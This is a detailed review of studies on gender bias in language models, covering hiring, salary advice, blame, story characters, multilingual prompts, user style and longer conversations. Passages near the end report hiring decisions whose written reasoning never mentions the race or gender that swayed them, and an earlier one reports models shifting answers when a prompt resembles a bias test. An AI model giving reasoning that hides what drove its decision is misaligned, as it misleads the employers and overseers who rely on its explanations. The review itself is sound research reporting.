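| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral's average looks balanced, but order decided almost every case, so gender could hardly make a difference. The researchers report that most models tend to favour men. In the original order, however, the models split three to three, and on average only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men, with effect sizes of about 1.37 and 0.36. Such large effects are less surprising when the prompt contains nothing about the candidates except their titles. The test comes closer to measuring which sex a model associates with a job than how it would assess a real applicant.

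The evidence that men get the better-paid jobs is stronger. The researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half the jobs, then compared the advertised wages. Five of the six models chose women for lower-paid jobs, while Llama 3 chose them for better-paid ones. The wage gap among those five was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and Granite but about 57% for Ministral, whose choices are the hardest to interpret.

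Llama 3.1's wage gap seems to come from the kinds of job it assigned to each sex. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. It was more likely to choose a woman when the advertisement mentioned flexible schedules, and a man when it mentioned travel or night shifts. When the researchers compared its choices among similar jobs in the same occupation and state, the wage gap disappeared.

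### Assessing one applicant at a time

The preference for women nearly vanished when Rozado asked the same 22 models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored negligibly higher (d = 0.09), and no model showed a significant difference. This is probably because a forced choice magnifies small preferences. If a woman's name adds a tenth of a point, it will rarely change the choice when one CV is clearly better, but it will always decide the choice when the CVs are otherwise equal.

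Scoring applicants separately doesn't always remove the gap. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and changed the details that signalled race and gender. They report moderate disparities. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where one of the researchers works, 11 models rated women and minorities higher than White men, often by only "a few percentage points". The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, removed the interview transcripts or described the district as mostly White.

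The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked, in separate prompts, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, so a model that accepted 50 out of 100 men would accept about 57 out of 100 women.

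In one master's thesis, most of the models tested offered women less money than men, though GPT-4 and Gemini did not. Overall, the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, for Mistral in consulting. The thesis dates from 2024 and also tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so its figures may not apply to current systems.

### Bias in the wording of reference letters

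A model that writes a reference letter can favour one applicant through its adjectives, even though it makes no choice and gives no score. *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of this, found that model-written letters tended to emphasise warmth for women and leadership for men. Both kinds of letter are complimentary, but the difference matters if the reader is hiring a manager and values leadership more than warmth.

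Letters written by people differ in a similar way. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. They removed the names, replaced every masculine word with its feminine equivalent and trained language models to guess each applicant's gender from the remaining text.

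The best model was right 63% of the time, but always guessing "male" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the letters were about men. A fairer measure averages the success rates for the two sexes. The model correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. So the letters still contained some information about gender, but not much.

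The researchers then estimated which words influenced the guesses most. "Delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" pointed to a woman, while "humble", "military" and "combat" pointed to a man. Some of these associations may reflect fact, since more of the men may have served in the military. Masking the most revealing words barely reduced the best model's average success rate. Clues to gender seem to be spread across the whole letter, which makes them hard to remove without also removing other information about the applicant.

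### Blame for the same misconduct

Models also judge people when users ask for advice about conflicts. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios for a test called GAMA-Bench. The user describes their own bad behaviour and asks whether it was reasonable, so the model judges the user, unlike in the hiring audits. In one scenario, the user keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

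All ten models were harsher on men. In relationship conflicts, they put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women. Answers for men also contained 3.3 more punitive words on average, and a larger share of the text in answers for women expressed empathy.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers and could also have been biased. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-5.4, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Human annotators, who did not know the user's gender or the study's hypothesis, agreed with Gemini about blame in 78% of 200 pairs of answers.

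A more serious problem is that the relationship scenarios change both people's genders at once. When the user becomes a man, the partner becomes a woman, so the gap could come from models being harsher on men or more protective of women. In conflicts with strangers and colleagues, where only the user's gender was stated, the gap in full blame was about 6 points, and 2.6 points for GPT-5.4.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum, each rewritten in all four combinations of gender for the person asking and the other party. Popular AI reports the results for four models in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026). The odds that a model blamed the person asking were 9 to 52% lower if that person was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times higher if the other party was a woman.

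Odds 2.7 times higher raise the chance that a model blames the person from 50% to 73% in an evenly balanced dispute, but only from 2% to about 5% in a clear case. A large change in odds can therefore alter only a minority of verdicts, as it did here. The results also suggest that much of the relationship gap in GAMA-Bench may come from sympathy for the female partner.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested moral judgments about harm. The newsletter Popular AI reports that three of the ten models showed no difference by gender. It also describes a study of relationship scenarios in which men received only 0.16 points more blame than women on a scale from 0 to 7.

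### Why the results disagree

Model size explains little of the difference in bias between models. Rozado found no link between size and bias, and the small model Gemma 2 favoured women both in his audit and in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's. Si and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that larger models are more biased. In relationship conflicts, the gender gap in full blame grew from 3 points in the smallest version of Qwen3 to 26 in a version about 13 times larger, but in public conflicts it fell from 11 points to almost nothing.

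A popular explanation for the preference for women is that developers overcorrect when they use post-training to remove a bias against women. Knowledge at Wharton raises this possibility, and Gerszberg and colleagues speculate about something similar. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) provides some support. It audits 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, with 48,048 pairs of applications per model, and reports that the direction of the bias reversed between generations. Models that favoured Black applicants' names also tended to favour women's, and the only model that favoured White applicants' names also favoured men's.

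Overcorrection would produce a reversal between model generations. But newer models also differ from GPT-3.5 in their training text, size and design. Rozado notes that the preference could come from pretraining, if the corpus contains many texts that argue for favouring disadvantaged groups.

A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training, as Si and colleagues did with a small version of Qwen3. In relationship conflicts, the pretrained model used about one more punitive word for women than for men, while the post-trained model used three more for men than for women, as the overcorrection hypothesis predicts. In public conflicts, the pretrained model already used about three more punitive words for men, and post-training reduced the gap to about one, whereas overcorrection would have widened it. This is only one small model, and pretrained models often answer questions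 erratically, but the results suggest that post-training doesn't simply push every judgment in women's favour.

The form of the question seems to matter more. The models Rozado tested favoured women when they had to choose between candidates, but barely at all when they scored CVs separately. Those tested by Gerszberg and colleagues favoured women in hiring but men in salary. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also told Llama 3.1 to adopt different personalities. It chose women for 95% of jobs when its persona was very open to new experience, and for 11% when its persona was disagreeable, although in the latter case it mostly refused to choose. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese context, likewise suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job advertisement.

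This makes the hiring results easier to reconcile with the salary advice. A model can associate women with lower pay and still choose a woman when two CVs are nearly equal, so an employer can't infer from a salary audit how the same model will assess applicants.

### Realistic prompts and edits inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models showed almost no bias in a hiring test when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then kept that instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points.

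Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The gender effects were generally smaller than the racial ones. The bias remained about the same when the researchers deleted the careers-page language about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language did not cause it.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for women. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing only the candidate's demographic details had reversed the decision, and the model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

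Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed how the models process gender internally. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that corresponds to gender. While the model reads a new CV, software moves each activation to the midpoint along that direction:

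v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the gender direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about men average 7 and texts about women average 3, so b is 5. If Emily's CV is at 3.4 and James's is at 6.8, the edit moves both to 5 and leaves the parts of each activation at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers applied this edit in every layer of the model and did the same for race.

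The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 2.5 points in every scenario, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not have removed. The edit lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four models and by 3.7 points for the other. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who uses Claude or ChatGPT through an ordinary subscription cannot apply it.

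## Prompts that leave gender unstated

In the salary and hiring audits, researchers put a gender in the prompt and looked for its effect. They can also leave gender out and see which one the model supplies. If they ask for a story about a surgeon, for example, the name or pronoun the model uses usually shows whether the character is a man or a woman. As in the other audits, they send the same prompt many times, each in a separate conversation so that one story can't influence the next, and count the men and women.

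### More women, but in a stereotyped order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to write the opening of a story. The prompts gave the main character's occupation but not their gender, and asked for the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 in total. The researchers used software to infer gender from the names, and it matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

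Most of the characters were women, typically between 65% and just over 80% depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, compared with 5 for men. On average, men's share of GPT-4o's characters in an occupation was 19 percentage points below their share of the US workforce.

The researchers then ranked the occupations by their share of women and compared each model's ranking with workforce statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each occupation seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the workforce statistics, which means that it ordered about 78% of pairs the same way as the ratings and 77% the same way as the statistics.

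All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with workforce data, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect perceptions of jobs more than the real workforce. The difference is tiny for GPT-4o but larger for Gemma 2 27B, which matched the ratings on 86% of pairs and the workforce data on 81%. There is stronger evidence that adding women to nearly every occupation left the stereotyped order of occupations in place.

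The overall share of women and the ordering of occupations are therefore separate measures. The table shows the percentage of women in stories by three invented models.

| Occupation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Engineer | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| Carpenter | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Model A passes a test of the overall share, although it makes every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man. Model B fails that test but passes a test of ordering, because a character's job has no bearing on their gender. Model C fails both tests and most resembles the models in the study.

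Averages can also hide how little a model varies gender within one occupation. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of profiles and Gemini 2.5 to 89%.

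In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the workforce's. In 20 of those 27, the model made women the majority in a male-dominated field. For example, all four models made most of their chefs women, although about 23% of American chefs are women.

### Where the extra women come from

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause. GPT-2 XL, which predates today's intensive post-training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so comparing the two provides only weak evidence for this explanation.

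*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed one model, OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. Each copy wrote about workers in 15 occupations. Compared with the pretrained copy, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on sample answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

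Multiplying the odds that a person is a woman by 3.14 would raise women's share from 50% to 76% in one occupation but only from 5% to 14% in another. Women's share can therefore rise in every occupation while the differences between occupations still follow stereotypes. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

The margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that each stage added to the one before. The pretrained copy can't follow instructions and needed a different prompt, which may account for part of the first increase. In nearly all of the 84 occupations, the pretrained copy already made characters female more often than women's share of the workforce would predict. Post-training seems to have strengthened this existing tendency, which only partly fits the overcorrection hypothesis from the hiring audits.

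### When the default is male

Other requests produce mostly men. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question, and the answers mostly followed the local survey results, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models.

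The researchers then asked the models for films, podcasts and other media featuring a person in each role. The average share of men rose from 44% to 66%, and for cooks from 16% to 79%. The lower figures are conversions from a five-point scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili and absent in Hausa. English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria produced only small, statistically insignificant shifts, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Chen and colleagues because their own prompts specified a nationality and used several languages, and because the two teams identified gender differently.

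In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to complete sentences about people with particular physical attributes, such as long hair. When the prompt resembled a test of gender bias, for instance by mentioning a "gendered pronoun", the models shifted from "he" towards "they". Slight edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed or reversed the measured bias. A request for a story looks less like a test, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose it.

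### Names in Persian and English

Persian pronouns don't distinguish men from women, so a Persian story may never reveal a character's gender. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) therefore asked models to name characters. In one prompt, they described a character who likes green and asked for a name. The 96 prompts covered 66 academic fields, 10 professions, 10 colours and 10 sports, and the researchers sent each prompt 100 times to four models in both Persian and English.

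When prompted in Persian, the models gave mainly men's names for most academic fields. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no women's names for engineering and technology or for business and economics. All four models gave plumbers and carpenters almost only men's names, while nurses and people who like pink mostly got women's names. Names were most rigidly gendered in sport, with almost no women's names for football or boxing in Persian or English. English prompts produced more women's names overall, especially for academic fields in GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1.

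To compare the models, Kalhor and Bahrak calculated |2p − 1| for each item, where p is the share of women's names, and averaged the results. A score of 0 means an even split and 1 means all the names belong to one gender. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest in every category except English academic fields, where DeepSeek R1 did. Gemini's scores for professions, colours and sports were close to 1. GPT-4o mini and Qwen QwQ 32B were more balanced.

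The paper concludes that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but by its own index they are greater in English for every model except Gemini. The index measures how uneven the gender split is, regardless of which gender is favored. If a model gives women's names to 30% of characters in Persian and 80% in English, it scores 0.4 in Persian and 0.6 in English. The results therefore support the claim that Persian prompts produce fewer women's names, but not that the gender split is generally more uneven in Persian.

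### Languages with grammatical gender

Translating the English prompts into Spanish doesn't work either, because a request for a story about an engineer has to use *ingeniero* or *ingeniera*, and the ending supplies a gender. Italian endings revealed the student's gender in much the same way in the audit of degree advice. Fill-in-the-blank prompts have a similar problem, since a model that completes "Ella es ___" ("She is ___") with *ingeniera* may only be following the grammar.

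*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) removes both the person and the job from the sentence so that the grammar can't give away the answer. For someone who works at a technology company, the model chooses between *Él/ingeniero* and *Ella/ingeniera*, which are both grammatical. The audit uses 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French or German, divided equally among gender, race and religion. Each model answers each item ten times.

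The score measures how far the ten answers are from an even split. A model that picks the stereotyped version 8 times scores 0.6 (|8 − 5| ÷ 5), but so does one that picks it twice. Choosing at random would give an average score of about 0.25, because ten random choices often split unevenly. The table shows the average scores for gender.

| Models | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
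| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Spanish had the highest scores for gender, but the posts differ between languages, so language may not be the reason. Religion scored higher than gender in every combination of model and language. The commercial models' gender answers split more evenly than coin flips would. This may be because the models tended to pick whichever option came first, as in the hiring audits. Since the order varied, those picks would even out.

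Although the audit appeared in November 2026, all six models date from 2023 or 2024, so these scores don't describe current chatbots.

Another solution is to use job titles that have the same form for both sexes. Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, wrote Italian sentences with such titles. In one, a manager and an assistant talk on the phone because "she" was late, and the model is asked who was late. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the assistant every time, and GPT-4o mini did so 97% of the time. When the pronoun was "he", GPT-4o mini named the manager 94% of the time. These models are also old, but grammar can't explain their answers, because the pronoun could refer to either person.

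*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which doesn't mark gender, and found that every system favored masculine job titles. But Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown, so a count of masculine titles mixes grammatical convention with stereotype. Differences between occupations are better evidence of stereotype.

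### Choosing a yardstick

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six recent models each create a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. A model equally likely to create a woman or a man would reach at least 77% only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether this is a fault depends on the share of women it is compared with, and counting characters doesn't settle what that share should be. The table compares the model at 77% with an imaginary one at 33%, assuming that neither asks the user anything and both give every character a gender.

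| Yardstick | 77% women | 33% women |
|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives (33.0% women) | 44 points too high | Passes |
| US population (49.8% women) | 27 points too high | 17 points too low |
| Even split (50%) | 27 points too high | 17 points too low |
| Neutral wording | Fails | Fails |
| Ask the user first | Fails | Fails |

Zheng and colleagues argue that a single story cannot get an invented executive's gender wrong, because the character has no true gender. Only the pattern across many stories can be fair or unfair. They reject the workforce's gender make-up as the usual target because it results partly from unequal access to education and jobs, and fiction has no general duty to reproduce it. They would accept that target for a stated purpose, such as simulating a workforce. For ordinary stories set in a country, they prefer to match the gender make-up of its population, counting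 every resident equally.

For men and women, this is almost the same as an even split. For religion, an even split would give a tiny faith as many characters as a large one, and dividing one faith into two categories would increase its total share.

Neutral wording may hide a gender skew without removing it. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete 23,800 short stories about talking animals. In 57.2% of them, the model used "it" or "they" or repeated the animal's name. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%, so about 95% of the animals with a gender were male. When people completed a nearly identical story, about 75% of the animals they gave a gender were male. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, made 65.2% of all its animals male. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have focused on correcting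 stories about human occupations.

Asking the user about gender makes most sense when the text is about a real person. If a user wants a reference letter for a colleague, or a translation of a sentence about their doctor, they probably know the person's gender. For a bedtime story about a bear, the question would mostly be a nuisance.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper about image generators, proposes that whoever sets a target should declare it and report how closely the output matches. It doesn't try to find the correct target. Getting a model to meet the target is a separate problem. When Kazemi and colleagues told models to include balanced representation, all but one overshot towards women, and the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling models to match the real demographics produced no reliable improvement.

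### From a skewed count to harm

None of these studies measured how the output affects readers. Zheng and colleagues point out that showing harm would require evidence of who sees the output, how it affects them and by how much. Hearing one story about a male bear does a child no obvious harm. Any effect would presumably build up over many stories, alongside books and films that have their own imbalances.

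A model's fictional characters are also a poor guide to its advice. Van der Linden and colleagues collected character profiles that included salaries. In the occupations they could compare, American men earned a median of $7,592 more than women, but the median gap between male and female characters was zero in three of the four models. An auditor who saw only those profiles would have had little reason to expect the gaps that other researchers found when users asked what salary to request.

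## Experiments on the user's wording and on longer conversations

Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't state their gender, but the chatbot often has other clues, such as their writing style, a husband or hobby they mentioned several messages earlier, or facts the service saved from previous chats. An audit that sends one message containing "I am a woman" doesn't test the effect of these clues.

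Users seldom ask a chatbot to save such facts. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their chat histories. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request. ChatGPT had stored names for 63% of the participants. Stored facts can also affect tasks where they should make no difference. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding.

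### One request in two styles

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether writing style alone changes what a chatbot produces. They took 427 writing requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features and made the request more direct. "Hedged" and "direct" describe the two versions better than "female" and "male", because many men hedge and many women don't.

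In one pair, the direct version is "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the hedged version is "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team".

The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They scored the replies with standard formulas, including one that estimates the school grade a reader needs from word and sentence length. Replies to hedged requests were generally easier to read and less formal, with shorter words. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or in a score for confident language, even though the hedged requests were 7 to 60 times as polite by the same measure. Van Koevering and Field infer that models match politeness to the document rather than to the user's style.

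The effects of wording are small in absolute terms, although the paper describes them as large. In a follow-up with GPT-4, job applications averaged a grade level of 13.3 for hedged requests and 13.7 for direct ones. For emails, the averages were 9.6 and 9.9, a difference too small to notice in a single email.

The results were strongest for emails and job applications, although Mistral's job applications barely differed. For resignation letters, Gemma and Mistral showed no significant differences, but 27 requests are too few to detect a small effect. The paper gives two p-values for the formality of GPT-4's resignation letters, 0.033 in the text and 0.239 in the appendix, so that result is best ignored. The direction reversed on one measure, with GPT-4's emails using a more varied vocabulary when the request was hedged.

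### Did the rewriting change the task?

Replies to the hedged and direct versions of a request could differ because the versions ask for different things. To check for this, Van Koevering and Field had three people compare 60 rewritten requests with their originals. By majority vote, 57 kept the same task, though a rating of "somewhat similar" was enough to pass. The raters didn't compare the hedged and direct versions with each other.

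Some rewrites did change the request. In one example, the user wants a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The hedged version adds that the letter should sound more engaging and mentions "bringing out her passion", while the direct version has neither the instruction nor the pronoun. A warmer, less formal letter would be the right response to the hedged version. The pronoun may come from the instructions to GPT-4 for the hedged versions, which included using more pronouns such as "she" and "her".

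Another problem with the mid-year review pair is that "Let's compose an email together" invites conversation, and the reply offers to help before it gets to the email. If the formulas scored the whole reply, this chatty opening would lower the formality score even if the email itself were as formal as the other one in the pair.

Raters also scored the requests for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. Real WildChat requests averaged 4.37 and direct rewrites 4.33, but hedged rewrites averaged only 3.35, so the experiment compares fairly natural requests with rather artificial ones. The researchers also found hedges in only about 5% of the WildChat prompts they checked and tag questions in under 1%, while their hedged email requests averaged nine hedges each.

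### Mirroring, and whether plainer is worse

Models may simply copy the user's style. To test this, Van Koevering and Field used regressions to predict the complexity of each reply from the complexity of its prompt. The relationship was strongest in job applications, where the number of different words in the prompt explained 34% of the variation in the reply. For the readability of emails, the prompt explained 8%. In Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering says that mirroring accounted for "a third or less".

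But these percentages describe the variation among all the replies, not the gap between the two versions. Most of the variation probably comes from the tasks, since a note about a team lunch needs simpler language than a complaint to a landlord. Suppose the grade levels of the replies have a standard deviation of 3, and replies to hedged requests average 0.4 lower. The choice of version then explains about 0.4% of the variation (0.2² ÷ 3²). If mirroring explained 8% of the variation, it could in principle produce the whole gap. A better test would check whether replies to hedged and direct requests still differ when the requests are equally complex.

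The researchers' other check comes closer to this. They tested whether hedges and similar features that carried over into the replies could explain the gap. These features explained only part of it, and only for a few of the measures.

It is also unclear whether plainer text is worse. Anjalie Field argues in the same article that colleagues will judge a user by the email she sends. That is plausible for a cover letter, but a busy colleague may prefer the plainer email. The researchers had GPT-4, rather than human readers, compare 105 pairs of its own replies. It judged the writer of the reply to the direct version more competent in 25 pairs, judged the writer of the reply to the hedged version more competent in 11, and rated 67 as ties. Van Koevering's summary, that the AI mostly chose the replies to male-associated language, is true only if one leaves out the ties. All four models are also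 old by 2026 standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the systems most people now use.

### Why hiding names would not be enough

In the follow-up, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common male or female first name to each request. Wording had about the same effect as before, while names had no significant effect on any measure. Names alone did change salary advice in other audits, so their influence seems to depend on the task. A salary question leaves more room for assumptions about the person asking than a request to sign a letter with a given name.

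The researchers then looked for both cues in the small Llama model's activations, using simple classifiers called linear probes. Probes for both cues were most accurate at layer 5 of 28, where they recognised the hedged version 98.8% of the time and the gender of the name 71.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The probes are weak evidence for this, because a model can represent two things in the same layer without connecting them, and the researchers describe the two representations as largely independent. A probe trained only on names would be more convincing evidence if it also classified hedged requests as female. The difference in accuracy isn't surprising, because the researchers averaged the activations over all the words, and hedges appear throughout the request while a name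 is one word.

They also replaced the activations from a hedged request with those from its direct counterpart, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Replacing activations in early layers changed them most. But this method swaps everything that differs between the two requests, including any difference in content, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style.

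If women hedge more and hedged requests get plainer replies, women will get plainer replies more often, even if the model doesn't associate hedging with women. Removing names and pronouns from prompts would not remove this difference.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Software could rewrite every request in a neutral style, but that uses extra computation and may override what the user wanted. Editing activations worked poorly in this case. When the researchers used it to push Llama towards the direct style, the model's formatting broke down, and a stronger push made it repeat single words. The researchers would rather train models to write for the reader of the document, whatever the style of the request.

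### What models infer from earlier messages

Kearney and colleagues used real people's chats instead of artificially rewritten ones. They took 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their gender, and added the same questions to the end of each. If the answers differ between women and men, something in the earlier messages must have caused the difference.

Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women, while Qwen3 suggested higher salaries to non-binary users than to men. These differences were small, averaging just over $400 at most. Both models were also less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility.

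Women and men may have talked about different subjects, and some may have stated their gender outright, so this method can show that real conversations affect later answers but not that writing style is responsible. Van Koevering and Field controlled the wording better but had to use invented text.

Neplenbroek and colleagues controlled the subject matter instead. In their scripted conversations, a simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating an identity, and then asks for advice on neutral or stereotyped topics over six rounds. The researchers checked what each model had inferred about the user at four points. They used probes, compared the probabilities the model assigned to "female" and "male" as the next word in a sentence about the user, and asked the model questions.

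Asking the model directly was the least informative method. When users had not stated their identity, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers to questions such as "What is my gender?", even where the probes showed a clear shift. Indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user, sometimes revealed the model's assumption. When stereotyped topics conflicted with the user's stated gender, Gemma 2 9B mentioned the wrong gender in these answers more often than after neutral conversations, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

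A probe can find information that the model never uses in its answers, so a shift in the probe's output doesn't prove that the user gets different advice. The scripts also contained more stereotypes than most real conversations would.

The researchers tried to correct the inferences by pushing the models' activations towards the identity the user had stated, which worked well. When users hadn't stated one, the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information" instead, but the models' answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

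### Bias that appears after several turns

Scripted tests are limited because the user's next message ignores what the chatbot has just said. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play the user. They gave it a stereotype, such as that women are emotional, and told it not to state the stereotype but to write each new message in response to the chatbot's previous answer. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each answer endorsed or excused the stereotype. The test covered six models and 240 stereotypes, 40 of them about gender.

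When asked a single direct question about a stereotype, Llama 3.1 8B gave a biased answer 4.2% of the time. Over five turns, 18.8% of its conversations contained at least one biased answer. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to give a biased answer, which could account for the increase. If each answer had an independent 4.2% chance of being biased, about 19% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.958⁵). For Qwen3 8B, the same calculation gives 50%, but the actual figure was 18%.

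The rate per turn did not rise steadily either. By contrast, the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) warns that a slight gender bias early in a conversation can intensify as the conversation continues. In Hida and colleagues' test, bias more often appeared and disappeared from turn to turn. Depending on the model, 8 to 11% of conversations had their first biased answer in turns 6 to 10, so a five-turn test would have missed it.

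Three of the researchers labelled 125 answers themselves, and their labels agreed moderately well with the AI judge's. A more basic limitation is that the test measures whether a model endorses stereotypes, not whether it treats female and male users differently.

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) compares users whose voices signal their age and gender. It starts with cases in which the models had turned everyone down, so a test of the first answer would find no bias. The speaker then tries to change the decision over four more turns. Older men succeeded most often and young women least often, but that comparison mixes age with gender. Gender mattered little for Qwen2.5 but more for GLM-4-Voice.

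### Biases that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a user or employer who reads it can still miss bias. Karvonen and Marks found hiring decisions that changed with race or gender even though the explanations mentioned neither. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) later automated the search for such cases.

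Their software works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might influence the decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether its changes of mind favour one side.
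4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these cases cite the feature, the software discards it, because the bias is out in the open.

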